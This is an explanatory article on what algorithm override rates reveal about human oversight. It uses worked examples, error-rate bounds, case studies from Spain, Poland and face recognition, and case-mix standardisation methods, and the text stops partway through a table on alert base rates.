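# Interpreting Override Rates as Evidence about Human Oversight

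## What an override rate counts

An override rate is the share of an algorithm's recommendations that human reviewers decline to follow. Hospitals, banks, courts and public agencies commonly use software that assesses a case and recommends a course of action. A person then decides, and a log records whether the decision matched the recommendation. Many organisations describe that person as a safeguard against the software's mistakes. The override rate is usually the easiest evidence for them to get on whether the safeguard has any effect, because they can calculate it from the existing log.

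An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations that a reviewer was free to accept or reject. A loan officer who was free to reject 400 recommendations and rejected 20 has an override rate of 5%.

### What a low or a high rate can mean

A loan officer who checks an algorithm's recommendations might override only 5 percent of them because the algorithm is nearly always right. An officer who clicks "accept" all day and stops only when something is obviously wrong could leave the same log.

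Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, discusses the audit in its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025*. The EDPS notes that the agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about whether the officers exercise their own judgment. The 95% figure alone is not enough to tell which interpretation is correct.

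A low override rate could result from good advice or, more worryingly, from automation bias, which means following a recommendation despite available information that it is wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two forms of this bias: people act on bad advice in the face of contrary evidence, or they fail to act because the system raised no alarm.

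A pathology experiment illustrates how much a log of agreements leaves out. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched from their first answer to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38, about 7% of all the assessments. An ordinary log would show 67 identical agreements. The experimenters could tell them apart only because they had recorded the first estimates and knew the correct answers.

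The correct answer can be hard to establish. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports a study in which 51 people labelled medical images with an AI's help. The researchers sorted each decision into one of four groups, according to whether the person agreed with the AI and whether that was the right thing to do. They then corrected the reference labels on five images, using an independent radiologist standard. This moved 101 agreements from "over-reliance" to "appropriate reliance" and 51 the other way. The override rate on those images stayed the same because no participant had changed a decision.

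High override rates are no easier to interpret. A reviewer who rejects 40% of recommendations may be exercising independent judgment, correcting a poor algorithm's errors, or simply distrusting the algorithm. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's recommendations even when they are better than one's own judgment. In the experiments Green reviews, people often discount accurate advice in this way, and they also rely on inaccurate advice, which is automation bias.

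*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts clinicians' overrides into five types by their source. The clinician may know something that is missing from the record, disagree on the same facts, have no time to act that day, follow a clinic protocol that takes precedence, or lack the skill or confidence to do what the software recommends. In the paper's example of the last type, a nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on a particular heart-failure drug refers the patient to a cardiologist, even though he accepts the evidence for the drug. If 35 of 50 clinicians did the same, the override rate would be 70% even though the recommendation was right. The paper also describes a clinician who accepts 95% of whatever the software proposes, and it treats her agreement as nearly uninformative. The scheme is a proposal from people at a company building such a system,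 and they have not yet reported tests of it. They also concede that clinicians do not label their overrides by type, so anyone using the scheme has to infer the type from patterns. Still, lack of time and lack of skill are reasons to override that have no bearing on whether the recommendation was correct.

### Why people ask for the figure

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output, and that they stay alert to automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that a human's presence alone does not meet this requirement. (The EU has postponed the duties for the Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and until then contracts mostly determine whether human review is real.) An override rate is an awkward measure of compliance, because the law requires that people be able to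 override and the rate measures how often they do. A reviewer with full authority to override an excellent algorithm might go a long time without doing so.

Data protection law gives a stronger reason to measure override rates. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it matters how much human involvement takes a decision out of that category. Green reads guidance from European regulators and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) as a warning that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decisions should count as solely automated. According to Data Protection Report, a legal news site, the ICO's position was narrower, and concerned reviewers who routinely agree and also cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed the output. The second condition leaves room for a reviewer who agrees often and for good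 reason. In a 2025 consultation, the Dutch data protection authority described counting how often an assessor rejects the algorithm's outcome as "a simple method" for monitoring human intervention and a starting point for evaluation, according to the text PPC Land quoted in *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*.

The EDPS similarly cites the VioGén figure as an example of what auditors should look at when checking whether operators rely uncritically on a system. Several papers from 2026 propose counting overrides routinely. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list clusters of clinicians' overrides among the signs of trouble in a diagnostic tool that a hospital's senior staff should watch for. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, asks for rejection and correction rates as proof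 of oversight, but warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily desirable. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing at all. That seems right provided the reviewer has seen enough cases to have met an error. The comparison is also more useful than the override rate alone, because the algorithm's accuracy limits what any given rate can mean.

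None of these proposals gets far without an agreed way of counting.

### One log, many rates

Take an invented example. A city council pays emergency housing grants. For each application, software recommends either refusing or paying a stated amount, and a caseworker decides. A caseworker who wants to depart from the recommendation must type a reason. If nobody opens the file within five working days, the recommendation takes effect by itself. Over three months the software makes 1,000 recommendations. In 200 of them a legal cap on repeat grants dictates refusal and the caseworker can only confirm it. The other 800 come out like this:

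| Outcome | Software recommended paying | Software recommended refusing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworker reversed the recommendation | 18 | 54 | 72 |
| Caseworker paid a different amount | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Caseworker opened the file and agreed | 274 | 86 | 360 |
| Nobody opened the file in time | 260 | 60 | 320 |
| Total | 600 | 200 | 800 |

Caseworkers departed from the recommendation 120 times. That is 12% of all 1,000 recommendations and 15% of the 800 where they had a choice. The 15% is the override rate as defined above. The difference grows with the number of cases where reviewers have no choice, so an agency that divides by all recommendations can lower its rate by adding rules that remove the choice, even if reviewers don't change how they review.

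Staff may also be free to override in theory but not in practice. Poland's public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, and client advisers had formal authority to change the result. The EDPS recounts that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Cases handled under a prohibition do not belong in the override rate's denominator, but an outsider with only the log could not remove them.

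The 320 files that nobody opened count as agreement because the recommendation stands by default, even though no person agreed to anything. Without them, the rate is 120 out of 480, or 25%. Something similar happens in recruitment. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring processes in which a manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and responses, while another candidate is rejected with a single click because of a low automated score. Pooling these cases averages decisions that received real review with decisions that received almost none.

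An override rate depends on how large a change must be to count. If only outright reversals qualify, the council's 120 overrides shrink to 72 and the rate falls from 15% to 9%. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes an "AI-Override Rate" for property-search software, counts modifying a suggestion as well as rejecting it, and includes adjusting a search filter. Singh and colleagues record accepting, modifying and rejecting as three separate outcomes, which keeps detail that a combined count would lose. Some responses are harder to classify. In the worked example by Gaube and colleagues, an air traffic controller can accept, override or modify the software's recommendation, but can also check with a pilot or supervisor first, switch the function off for a while, or escalate to technical staff. Switching the tool off is a more thorough rejection than any single override, but a controller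 who does so may then produce no overrides.

An override rate also depends on whose decision the log records. Suppose caseworkers at the council reverse 72 of the software's recommendations, or 9%. Supervisors then review every reversal and restore the software's recommendation in 24 cases, all of them refusals that caseworkers had changed to payments. That leaves 48 reversals, or 6%. The 9% rate is better evidence of whether caseworkers think for themselves, while the 6% rate describes the decisions applicants receive. An agency that reports 6% as the caseworkers' override rate makes them look more compliant than they are. The choice of whom and what to count is one reason to be careful with the differing override figures published for the child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

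The overall rate also hides the direction of the overrides. The council's caseworkers paid 54 of the 200 applicants whom the software would have refused (27%) and refused 18 of the 600 whom it would have paid (3%). They therefore overrode refusals at nine times the rate of approvals, which the overall figure of 9% doesn't show. In other settings, overrides mostly make decisions harsher. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants, in order to detain them. Lenders have separate names for the two directions, high-side and low-side overrides. A regulator worried about wrongful refusals would learn very little from a rate that combined them.

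So far the unit has been the recommendation, but overrides can also be counted by household. The software produces a new recommendation whenever an applicant sends in another document, so the 800 recommendations concern only 500 households. If caseworkers overrode at least one recommendation for 100 of those households, then 20% of households had an override, compared with 15% of recommendations. One can also calculate a rate for each caseworker. Suppose ten caseworkers handled 80 recommendations each, and two of them overrode 32 apiece while the other eight overrode 7 apiece. The total is still 120 overrides, or 15%, but two caseworkers have a rate of 40% and the other eight have a rate just under 9%.

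Finally, some systems recommend nothing. The hiring tool that Gaube and colleagues use as an example scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%, and the hiring manager decides whom to invite. There is nothing to override until somebody picks a cut-off and treats scores below it as "reject". Suppose the council's software had shown only a score, and an analyst later treated any score under 50 as a recommendation to refuse, which reproduces the 72 reversals in the table. Raising the cut-off to 60 would add 60 applicants to the recommended refusals, of whom the caseworkers had paid 50 and refused 10. The 50 payments would become overrides and the 10 refusals would stop being overrides, so the total would rise to 112 and the rate from 9% to 14%, even though the caseworkers' decisions were the same.

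The display can also directly affect how often people override. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) describes a system that shows experts a rating of how well each AI output matches the evidence, and cautions that people who see a low rating may override more often because of it. Those overrides would then not be independent evidence that the rating was accurate.

Depending on how it combines these choices, the council could truthfully report that its staff reversed 4.8% of the software's recommendations (48 surviving reversals out of 1,000) or that they changed 25% (120 departures out of 480 opened files). Either percentage is close to useless unless the council also prints the fraction behind it.

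### Alerts turn the picture around

Many medical systems respond after a clinician has made a decision instead of recommending one beforehand. For example, a doctor orders a drug, and the software interrupts with a warning that it may interact with something the patient already takes. Overriding the alert means going ahead with the order despite the warning.

Inattention has opposite effects on the override rate for recommendations and for alerts, because doing what one was going to do anyway counts as agreement with a recommendation but as an override of an alert. Someone who accepts every recommendation without paying attention has a rate near zero, while someone who dismisses every alert the same way has a rate near 100%.

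Alerts also select for disagreement, because they fire only when a person is already about to do what the software warns against. Suppose the council's software stayed silent until a caseworker was about to pay an applicant whom it would refuse. If caseworkers set out to pay 60 of the 200 applicants it would refuse, heeded the warning in 6 cases and went ahead in 54, they would pay the same 54 people as before. But the override rate would be 90% of alerts (54 out of 60), compared with 27% of recommended refusals. So when Singh and colleagues cite a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, those rates are high partly because of how alerts work, whether or not the alerts were any good. An alert log also omits the cases in which the software should have warned and did not, so an override rate can't count the errors of doctors who relied on its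 silence.

### What to publish beside the rate

A report of an override rate should at least give the numerator and denominator as whole numbers and the period they cover. Readers also need to know which cases left the reviewer no choice, what happened when nobody acted, whether partial changes count, and whose decision counts as final in the log. Overrides in each direction need separate figures. Ideally, the report also states how many reviewers there were, how widely their rates varied, what they saw on the screen, and how much effort an override took, since having to write a reason or get a supervisor's approval will discourage some people. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit guidance, tells organisations to log reviewers' challenges and overrides together with the considerations behind the final decision. Without those considerations, nobody can distinguish a disagreement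 from a shortage of time.

For the council, all this fits in a short paragraph:

From January to March, the software made 1,000 recommendations, and ten caseworkers could change 800 of them. The screen showed a recommended decision, and caseworkers had to give a written reason for every change. They opened 480 of the 800 files, and the other 320 recommendations took effect automatically. Caseworkers reversed 72 recommendations, 54 from refusal to payment and 18 from payment to refusal, and changed the amount in 48 more. Supervisors later restored 24 of the 54 refusals that had been reversed. Individual caseworkers changed between 9% and 40% of the recommendations they could have changed.

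## Comparing the override rate with the algorithm's error rate

An override rate that matches the algorithm's error rate doesn't show that reviewers are correcting its mistakes. If an algorithm gets 10% of cases wrong and its reviewers override 10% of its recommendations, the overridden recommendations might all have been correct.

### How the two rates are related

Reviewers override some wrong recommendations, which is the purpose of having reviewers, and some right ones, which creates new mistakes. The algorithm's error rate, e, is the share of its recommendations that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong recommendations that reviewers override. The needless-override rate, f, is the share of right recommendations that they override. Overrides of wrong recommendations therefore make up e × c of all recommendations, and overrides of right ones make up (1 − e) × f. Adding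 the two gives the override rate, r:

r = e·c + (1 − e)·f

For example, if an algorithm is wrong 10% of the time, and reviewers override 60% of its wrong recommendations and 5% of its right ones, the override rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 10.5%.

A log gives r, and a test of the algorithm's accuracy gives e. That is not enough to work out c and f, because one equation cannot determine two unknowns. Take 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers who override 100. Each case has only two possible decisions, such as paying or refusing, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision and overriding a right one always gives the wrong decision. All of the following are consistent with r = 10% and e = 10%:

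| What reviewers override | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Catch rate (c) | Needless-override rate (f) | Wrong final decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every wrong recommendation | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100% | 0% | 0 (0%) |
| A random tenth of all recommendations | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% | 10% | 180 (18%) |
| Only right recommendations | 0 of 100 | 100 of 900 | 0% | 11.1% | 200 (20%) |

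Without reviewers, 100 decisions would have been wrong. The random reviewers nearly double that number, and nothing in the log distinguishes them from the perfect reviewers.

The share of final decisions that are wrong is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f, the errors that reviewers missed plus the ones they introduced. Substituting the formula for r turns this into e + r − 2ec. So review reduces the number of errors only if ec is more than half of r, meaning that more than half of the overrides are of wrong recommendations. This assumes that all errors are equally bad, which is often untrue. In the 10% example, reviewers break even at a catch rate of 50%, where they override 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 50 of the 900 right ones. They can clearly tell the two apart, since they are nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, but the number of errors stays the same.

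Psychologists analyse such tasks with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to spot errors from the readiness to object. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. In the notation used here, its measure of ability is d′ = Φ⁻¹(c) − Φ⁻¹(f), where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Random overriding gives a d′ of zero, and the break-even reviewers have a d′ of about 1.6. A reviewer who merely becomes more suspicious will raise c, f and the override rate without raising d′.

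### What can still be concluded

The two rates do put limits on c and f. Reviewers cannot override more wrong recommendations than they override in total, so e·c is at most r, and therefore:

c ≤ r/e

If the override rate is 2% and the error rate is 10%, reviewers caught at most a fifth of the errors. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 were wrong and reviewers overrode 20. Even if all 20 overrides were correct, reviewers missed the other 80 errors.

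If the override rate r is larger than the error rate e, there were too few wrong recommendations to account for all the overrides, so reviewers must have needlessly overridden right ones amounting to at least r − e of all recommendations. With an override rate of 30% and an error rate of 10%, they needlessly overrode at least 20% of all recommendations, or 22% of the right ones.

An extremely suspicious reviewer comes close to this minimum. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee other systems' recommendations, illustrates its measures with an overseer that catches 99% of errors and needlessly overrides 58% of correct recommendations. If the algorithm had a 10% error rate, this overseer would override 62% of its recommendations. Subtracting the error rate from the override rate would show that at least 52% of all recommendations were needlessly overridden, which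 is almost exactly the true share.

With two possible decisions per case, the final error rate must also be at least the difference between r and e and at most their sum. If reviewers override 2% of decisions and the algorithm errs on 10%, between 8% and 12% of final decisions are wrong, so the reviewers cannot have changed the error rate much in either direction. If both rates are 10%, the range runs from 0% to 20%, so the reviewers may have corrected every error or doubled the number of errors, even though matching rates look the most reassuring. Comparing the two rates, as Ghanem proposes, can therefore reveal reviewers who override far too little or far too much, but a close match is not evidence of good review.

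### What counts as a wrong recommendation

Comparing the override rate with the algorithm's error rate, e, requires a standard for calling a recommendation wrong. Sometimes the standard is obvious, as when the task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person.

This comparison is harder to interpret when the algorithm forecasts risk. Suppose software estimates that each of 1,000 tenants has a 10% chance of falling behind on rent, and recommends no action for any of them. About 100 then fall behind. If the recommendations for those tenants count as errors, the error rate is about 10%, even if every forecast was as good as the available information allowed. Reviewers who see the same information as the software cannot tell which tenants will fall behind. If they override 100 recommendations, they are choosing at random and can expect to correct about 10 errors and override about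 90 correct recommendations. Trying harder would not help them catch more errors, because the files don't contain the information they would need.

An auditor could instead compare the algorithm's recommendation with what a competent panel would have recommended from the same file. By that standard, the error rate might be close to zero. Or the auditor could count only mistakes in the data and the rules, such as an income entered twice. Each standard gives a different e for the same log, and therefore a different limit on the catch rate. The outcome standard is also harder to apply because some outcomes can't be observed, such as whether a rejected borrower would have repaid.

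### Estimating the error rate

An agency can estimate e by having independent assessors check a random sample of all recommendations, both accepted and overridden. Most of the errors may be among the accepted recommendations, so the agency could miss them if it checked only the overrides, which it may prefer to do because these already come with a written reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of accepted recommendations for rubber-stamping.

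Suppose reviewers overrode 200 of 10,000 recommendations, or 2%. Assessors check a random sample of 100 overridden cases and 400 accepted ones, and find that the recommendation was wrong in 60 of the overridden cases and 36 of the accepted ones. Scaled up, that makes 120 wrong recommendations among the 200 overridden and 882 among the 9,800 accepted, or 1,002 in total, so e is about 10%. The assessors would have estimated 60% if they had checked only overrides, and 19% if they had combined the two samples without scaling.

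An audit like this also gives a direct estimate of the catch rate: 120 out of 1,002, or 12%. The formula c ≤ r/e would only have shown that it was at most 20%. The other 80 of the 200 overrides changed correct decisions to wrong ones, so review reduced the number of wrong decisions only from 1,002 to 962. The bounds are mainly useful to someone who has no such audit and must take the error rate from elsewhere, such as a vendor's accuracy test, which may have used easier cases.

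The assessors should reach their own decision before they see the algorithm's recommendation or the reviewer's response to it. Ghanem argues that a person who reads the recommendation before forming a view is no longer independent of the algorithm. This applies to assessors as much as to reviewers, and an assessor who leans towards the algorithm's recommendations will underestimate its error rate.

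Assessors also make mistakes, and these matter most when the algorithm is very accurate. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 1% of cases, and reviewers catch every error and override nothing else, so the override rate r is also 1%. If assessors misjudge 2% of cases in either direction, they will report an error rate of about 3%. The formula would then imply that these perfect reviewers caught at most a third of the errors.

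Even with perfect assessors, a sample gives only a range for e. If they check 200 randomly chosen recommendations and find 20 wrong, the estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 15%. With an override rate of 2%, the highest possible catch rate is about 30% at the lower end of that interval and 13% at the upper end. A careful report would therefore say that reviewers caught at most about 30% of errors, rather than the 20% implied by the point estimate. Sampling uncertainty also loosens the limit on needless overrides. An override rate of 12% would not prove that any overrides were needless, even though it exceeds the estimated error rate by two percentage points, because the true error rate could be 15%.

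### A near-zero rate: job seekers in Poland

Poland's profiling of job seekers had a very low override rate, but nobody had measured its error rate. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that the software scored each of 24 answers from 0 to 8 points and added up the scores. A total above 22 put a person in the second category, and a total above 59 put them in the third, which cut off access to most training and employment programmes.

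To change a category, counsellors had to type a justification, and a warning reminded them that the system recorded every change. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites ministry figures from 2015 according to which counsellors changed the category in 0.58% of cases. Of the counsellors, 49.3% had done so at least once. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) gives a looser figure of below 4%. The table shows the highest catch rate that each figure allows, given the assumed error rates in the first column.

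| Assumed error rate | Highest possible catch rate if r = 0.58% | Highest possible catch rate if r = 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 58% | 100% |
| 5% | 12% | 80% |
| 10% | 6% | 40% |
| 20% | 3% | 20% |

These limits hold even though the software chose between three categories. A counsellor could have replaced one wrong category with another, but that would only lower the share of errors that counsellors corrected.

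There is some indirect evidence about which row is realistic. The ministry had tuned the formula to put 20% of people in the first category, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. It later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found an internal estimate that this would change the category of more than 10% of the unemployed. If each person has one right category, at least one of the two formulas put each of those people in the wrong one. The formulas' error rates must therefore add up to more than 10%, so at least one formula was wrong more than 5% of the time. If that formula was in use when counsellors changed 0.58% of cases, they caught fewer than 12% of its errors.

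That argument assumes that a right category exists, which is debatable here. The law required help to suit a person's needs, but the ministry chose the formula to produce the proportions it wanted and did not try to estimate anyone's chances of finding work. More ordinary errors did occur. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports that Poland's supreme audit office found problems in most of the job centres it inspected. Job seekers misunderstood some of the questions, and it was unclear how to interpret the suggested answers, so people could end up in an unsuitable category. The auditors did not report how often this happened.

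Counsellors also influenced results in ways that the 0.58% override rate doesn't measure. They asked the questions and selected 16 of the 24 answers. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, for example, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" for homeless people. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur note that counsellors sometimes used the answers to influence the result. They could then get the category they wanted without an override appearing in the log. Some recorded overrides also may not have corrected errors. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), staff sometimes adjusted the category to meet the job seeker's expectations. The table therefore gives an upper limit only on the number of errors that counsellors corrected through overrides.

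### Is someone who never overrides reviewing at all?

Ghanem claims that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate "is not reviewing." Part of this claim follows from arithmetic. If r is zero, so are c and f, and the number of wrong decisions is the same as it would be without the reviewer.

A person who accepts a wrong recommendation may still have reviewed the case. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether an overseer has access to the signs of a fault and whether the overseer is able to notice them. Suppose a caseworker reads every page of a grant application and accepts the software's recommendation to pay, which is wrong because the applicant has an undeclared second income. If nothing in the file hints at that income, a more diligent caseworker would have accepted the recommendation too. To catch such errors, the agency would have to give caseworkers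 access to tax records.

It is safer to conclude from a zero override rate that overrides corrected no errors than that no one was reviewing. Half of Polish counsellors never changed a category, and by Ghanem's test they were not reviewing. Having too few cases is unlikely to explain most of these zero rates. Counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014, so at an assumed error rate of 5% a typical counsellor would have met about 12 wrong categories. It is plausible that many counsellors checked very little, because the average profiling interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, according to the ministry's statistics. But some worked for managers who prohibited overrides, and others may have dealt with their disagreements by choosing different answers, so the reason for a zero rate needs to be investigated. Ahn suggests examining how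 much time reviewers spend and what training they have, and reading individual cases alongside the rates.

A reviewer who overrides a wrong recommendation may not have understood what was wrong with it. *Beyond Accuracy* points out that a generally suspicious overseer will reject some errors by accident, so it also records whether the stated reason for a rejection names the criterion that the recommendation violated. An auditor could make the same comparison wherever reviewers have to give reasons.

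Ghanem also proposes a more direct test, which is to plant wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the reviewer catches. This measures c without inferring it from r. The test should include right recommendations that look odd, because scoring only the errors that people catch rewards them for being suspicious, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes. The main weakness is that planted errors may be easier to spot than the machine's own. To check for this, Ghanem suggests dividing the miss rate on the machine's own errors by the miss rate on errors planted independently. If reviewers miss 20% of planted errors but 40% of the machine's, the ratio is 2, and the test overstates how well they catch the machine's errors.

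### Catch rates for equally accurate algorithms

Researchers can study the errors of face recognition systems because they can know for certain who is in each photograph. Human reviewers don't necessarily judge the systems' matches well. Green cites research on a live system in London, where police judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers...* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people could detect false matches, in which an algorithm takes two different people for the same person. The false matches came from four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. The researchers set each algorithm to the same false match rates, and at every setting each one missed at most 1% of true matches.

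The 801 reviewers were volunteers without training in comparing faces. Each saw 12 pairs of photographs from one algorithm, nine of them false matches and three true matches. They rated on a seven-point scale how certain they were that the photographs showed the same person or different people, and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different". The false matches came from three levels of security. An algorithm would accept the pairs at the lowest level when set to allow one false match in 1,000 comparisons, but not when set to allow one in 10,000. It would accept the pairs at the highest level when set to allow one in 100,000, but not one in a million.

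Reviewers missed 8.5% of the false matches at the lowest level and 21% at the highest. A stricter setting leaves fewer errors, but the remaining ones involve people who look more alike. An organisation that makes its algorithm stricter may therefore lower the error rate while its reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

The share of false matches that reviewers caught at the highest level also varied by algorithm. The study's figures imply that they caught about 84% of the false matches from algorithm A and 83% from D, but only 76% from B and 71% from C. The researchers suggest that some algorithms may rely on facial features more like the ones people use, so the algorithms and the reviewers mistake the same pairs for matches.

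The comparison between algorithms rests on very few photographs. Each algorithm had about 200 reviewers, but at each level they all judged the same three false matches, which were the most similar-looking pairs the researchers could find. Algorithm C may have been unlucky in its three pairs. The reviewers also did not know what the algorithm had decided. In real use they would usually be told that it had found a match, which could make them less likely to object. Since nine of the 12 pairs showed different people, the reviewers may also have become too ready to answer "different". They gave that answer, or said they were unsure, for 33% of the true matches.

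Still, the numbers can illustrate how little an override rate might reveal about such a difference. Suppose a border agency reviews 1,000 matches, of which 100 are false, and its staff perform as the volunteers did at the highest level. With either algorithm, they would wrongly reject about 297 of the 900 true matches, since the volunteers' results on true matches did not differ significantly between algorithms. With algorithm A, they would also reject 84 false matches, for an override rate of 38.1%. With algorithm C, they would reject 71, for an override rate of 36.8%. The override rates differ by only 1.3 percentage points, but 29 people would get through on someone else's identity with algorithm C, compared with 16 with algorithm A.

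## Allowing for case mix, base rates and small numbers

Two offices can use the same algorithm and review its recommendations in the same way but report very different override rates, because one of them gets harder cases. An office's case mix is the proportions of easy, hard, low-risk and high-risk cases among those it reviews. Suppose reviewers everywhere override 2% of recommendations in easy cases and 20% in hard ones. An office where 90% of cases are easy will have an override rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. An office where half are easy will have a rate of 11%. A manager who compared only the overall rates might think the second office was almost three times as sceptical of the software.

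### Standardising the case mix

Direct standardisation corrects for this by calculating what each office's override rate would be if all offices had the same mix of cases. An analyst picks a reference mix, such as 70% easy and 30% hard, ideally close to the real mix across all offices. The analyst then calculates each office's rates for easy and hard cases and averages them, weighting them by the reference mix. Both offices have a standardised rate of 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20%, or 7.4%.

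Case mix can even reverse a comparison, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox:

| | Reviewer C | Reviewer D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate in easy cases | 1% | 3% |
| Override rate in hard cases | 15% | 25% |
| Share of cases that are hard | 80% | 10% |
| Overall override rate | 12.2% | 5.2% |
| Rate standardised to 70% easy, 30% hard | 5.2% | 9.6% |

C overrides less often than D in both easy and hard cases, but C's overall rate is more than twice D's because most of C's cases are hard. Standardising both reviewers' rates to any shared case mix would put C below D. When one reviewer overrides more in easy cases and the other more in hard ones, which of them looks more sceptical depends on the reference mix. For example, if one overrides 1% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, and the other overrides 5% and 15%, the first has the higher standardised rate only if more than about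 21% of the reference cases are hard. A report should therefore also print the separate rates for easy and hard cases.

Override rates can vary widely with case mix. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, analysed alerts about drug orders in a Seoul emergency department. Doctors overrode 49% of alerts for patients with nausea or vomiting and 86% for patients with cuts. Internal medicine doctors had 13% lower odds of overriding an alert than emergency doctors, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patient's complaint, the severity of the illness and the type of alert.

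Direct standardisation needs a reasonable number of cases in every group. If a reviewer has had only five hard cases, one more override among them raises the hard-case rate by 20 percentage points and the standardised rate by six. Analysts with many small groups therefore often use indirect standardisation. They calculate how many overrides an office would have had if its reviewers had overridden each kind of case at the average rate for all offices. They then divide the actual number by the expected number and multiply by 100, so a score of 100 means that the two are equal.

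In *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013) use two imaginary hospitals to show that comparing indirect scores between hospitals can mislead. Each hospital admits 5,000 patients, and in each 3% of urgent patients and 4% of non-urgent patients die, against national averages of 6% and 2%. The hospital with 1,000 urgent patients has 190 deaths against an expected 140, which gives it a score of 136. The hospital with 4,000 urgent patients has 160 deaths against an expected 260 and scores 61. A given patient would face the same risk in either hospital. The scores differ because each one weights performance by that hospital's own mix of patients. Each score can still be compared with the national average.

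Pouw and colleagues checked for this problem in 61 Dutch hospitals and found that it was small. Giving every hospital the average share of urgent patients changed no hospital's score by more than 5.5%. The problem could be larger in override data, and an office with enough cases in each group has no reason to take that risk.

### What standardisation cannot fix

Standardisation only corrects for differences that appear in the records. Suppose that "hard" cases are either files with a missing document, where reviewers everywhere override 10% of recommendations, or files with contradictory documents, where they override 40%. If contradictory files make up a third of the hard cases in one office and two-thirds in another, the offices will override 20% and 30% of their hard cases. Standardised to the 70/30 mix, their overall rates are 7.4% and 10.4%, even though their reviewers would treat any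 given file the same way.

Bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, suggest that such gaps are common. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted large sets of simple models to the decisions of 21 magistrates. For each magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions did not fit any of the good models. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these decisions, and every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the dataset lacked. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) gives a defendant's expressions of remorse as an example of information available to a judge but not to an algorithm.

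Offices may also use the same label differently. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* describes the "case-mix adjustment fallacy", the mistake of attributing any variation left after adjustment to quality of care. It cites British data in which differences in how hospitals coded and admitted patients could explain the variation. An office that marks a file as hard whenever a form is late will have many "hard" cases with few overrides, so standardisation will make it look more compliant than it is.

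Analysts should also use difficulty ratings made before the review. A reviewer who rates a case after overriding the recommendation may well call it hard because of the override, and adjusting for that rating would hide part of the behaviour the analyst wants to measure.

### Base rates

The override rate for alerts depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that have the condition the software looks for. If 1% of 10,000 drug orders are harmful, and an alert fires on 90% of the harmful orders and 10% of the harmless ones, there will be 90 correct alerts and 990 false alarms. Only 8.3% of the 1,080 alerts are correct, so a perfect reviewer, who heeds every correct alert and overrides every false one, will override 91.7% of the alerts.

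In general, if p is the base rate, s the share of harmful orders that trigger the alert and q the share of harmless orders that do, then:

share of alerts that are right = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·q)

The table applies this formula to the same alert at different base rates.

| Harmful orders (base rate) | Correct alerts | False alarms | Override rate of a perfect reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 99% |
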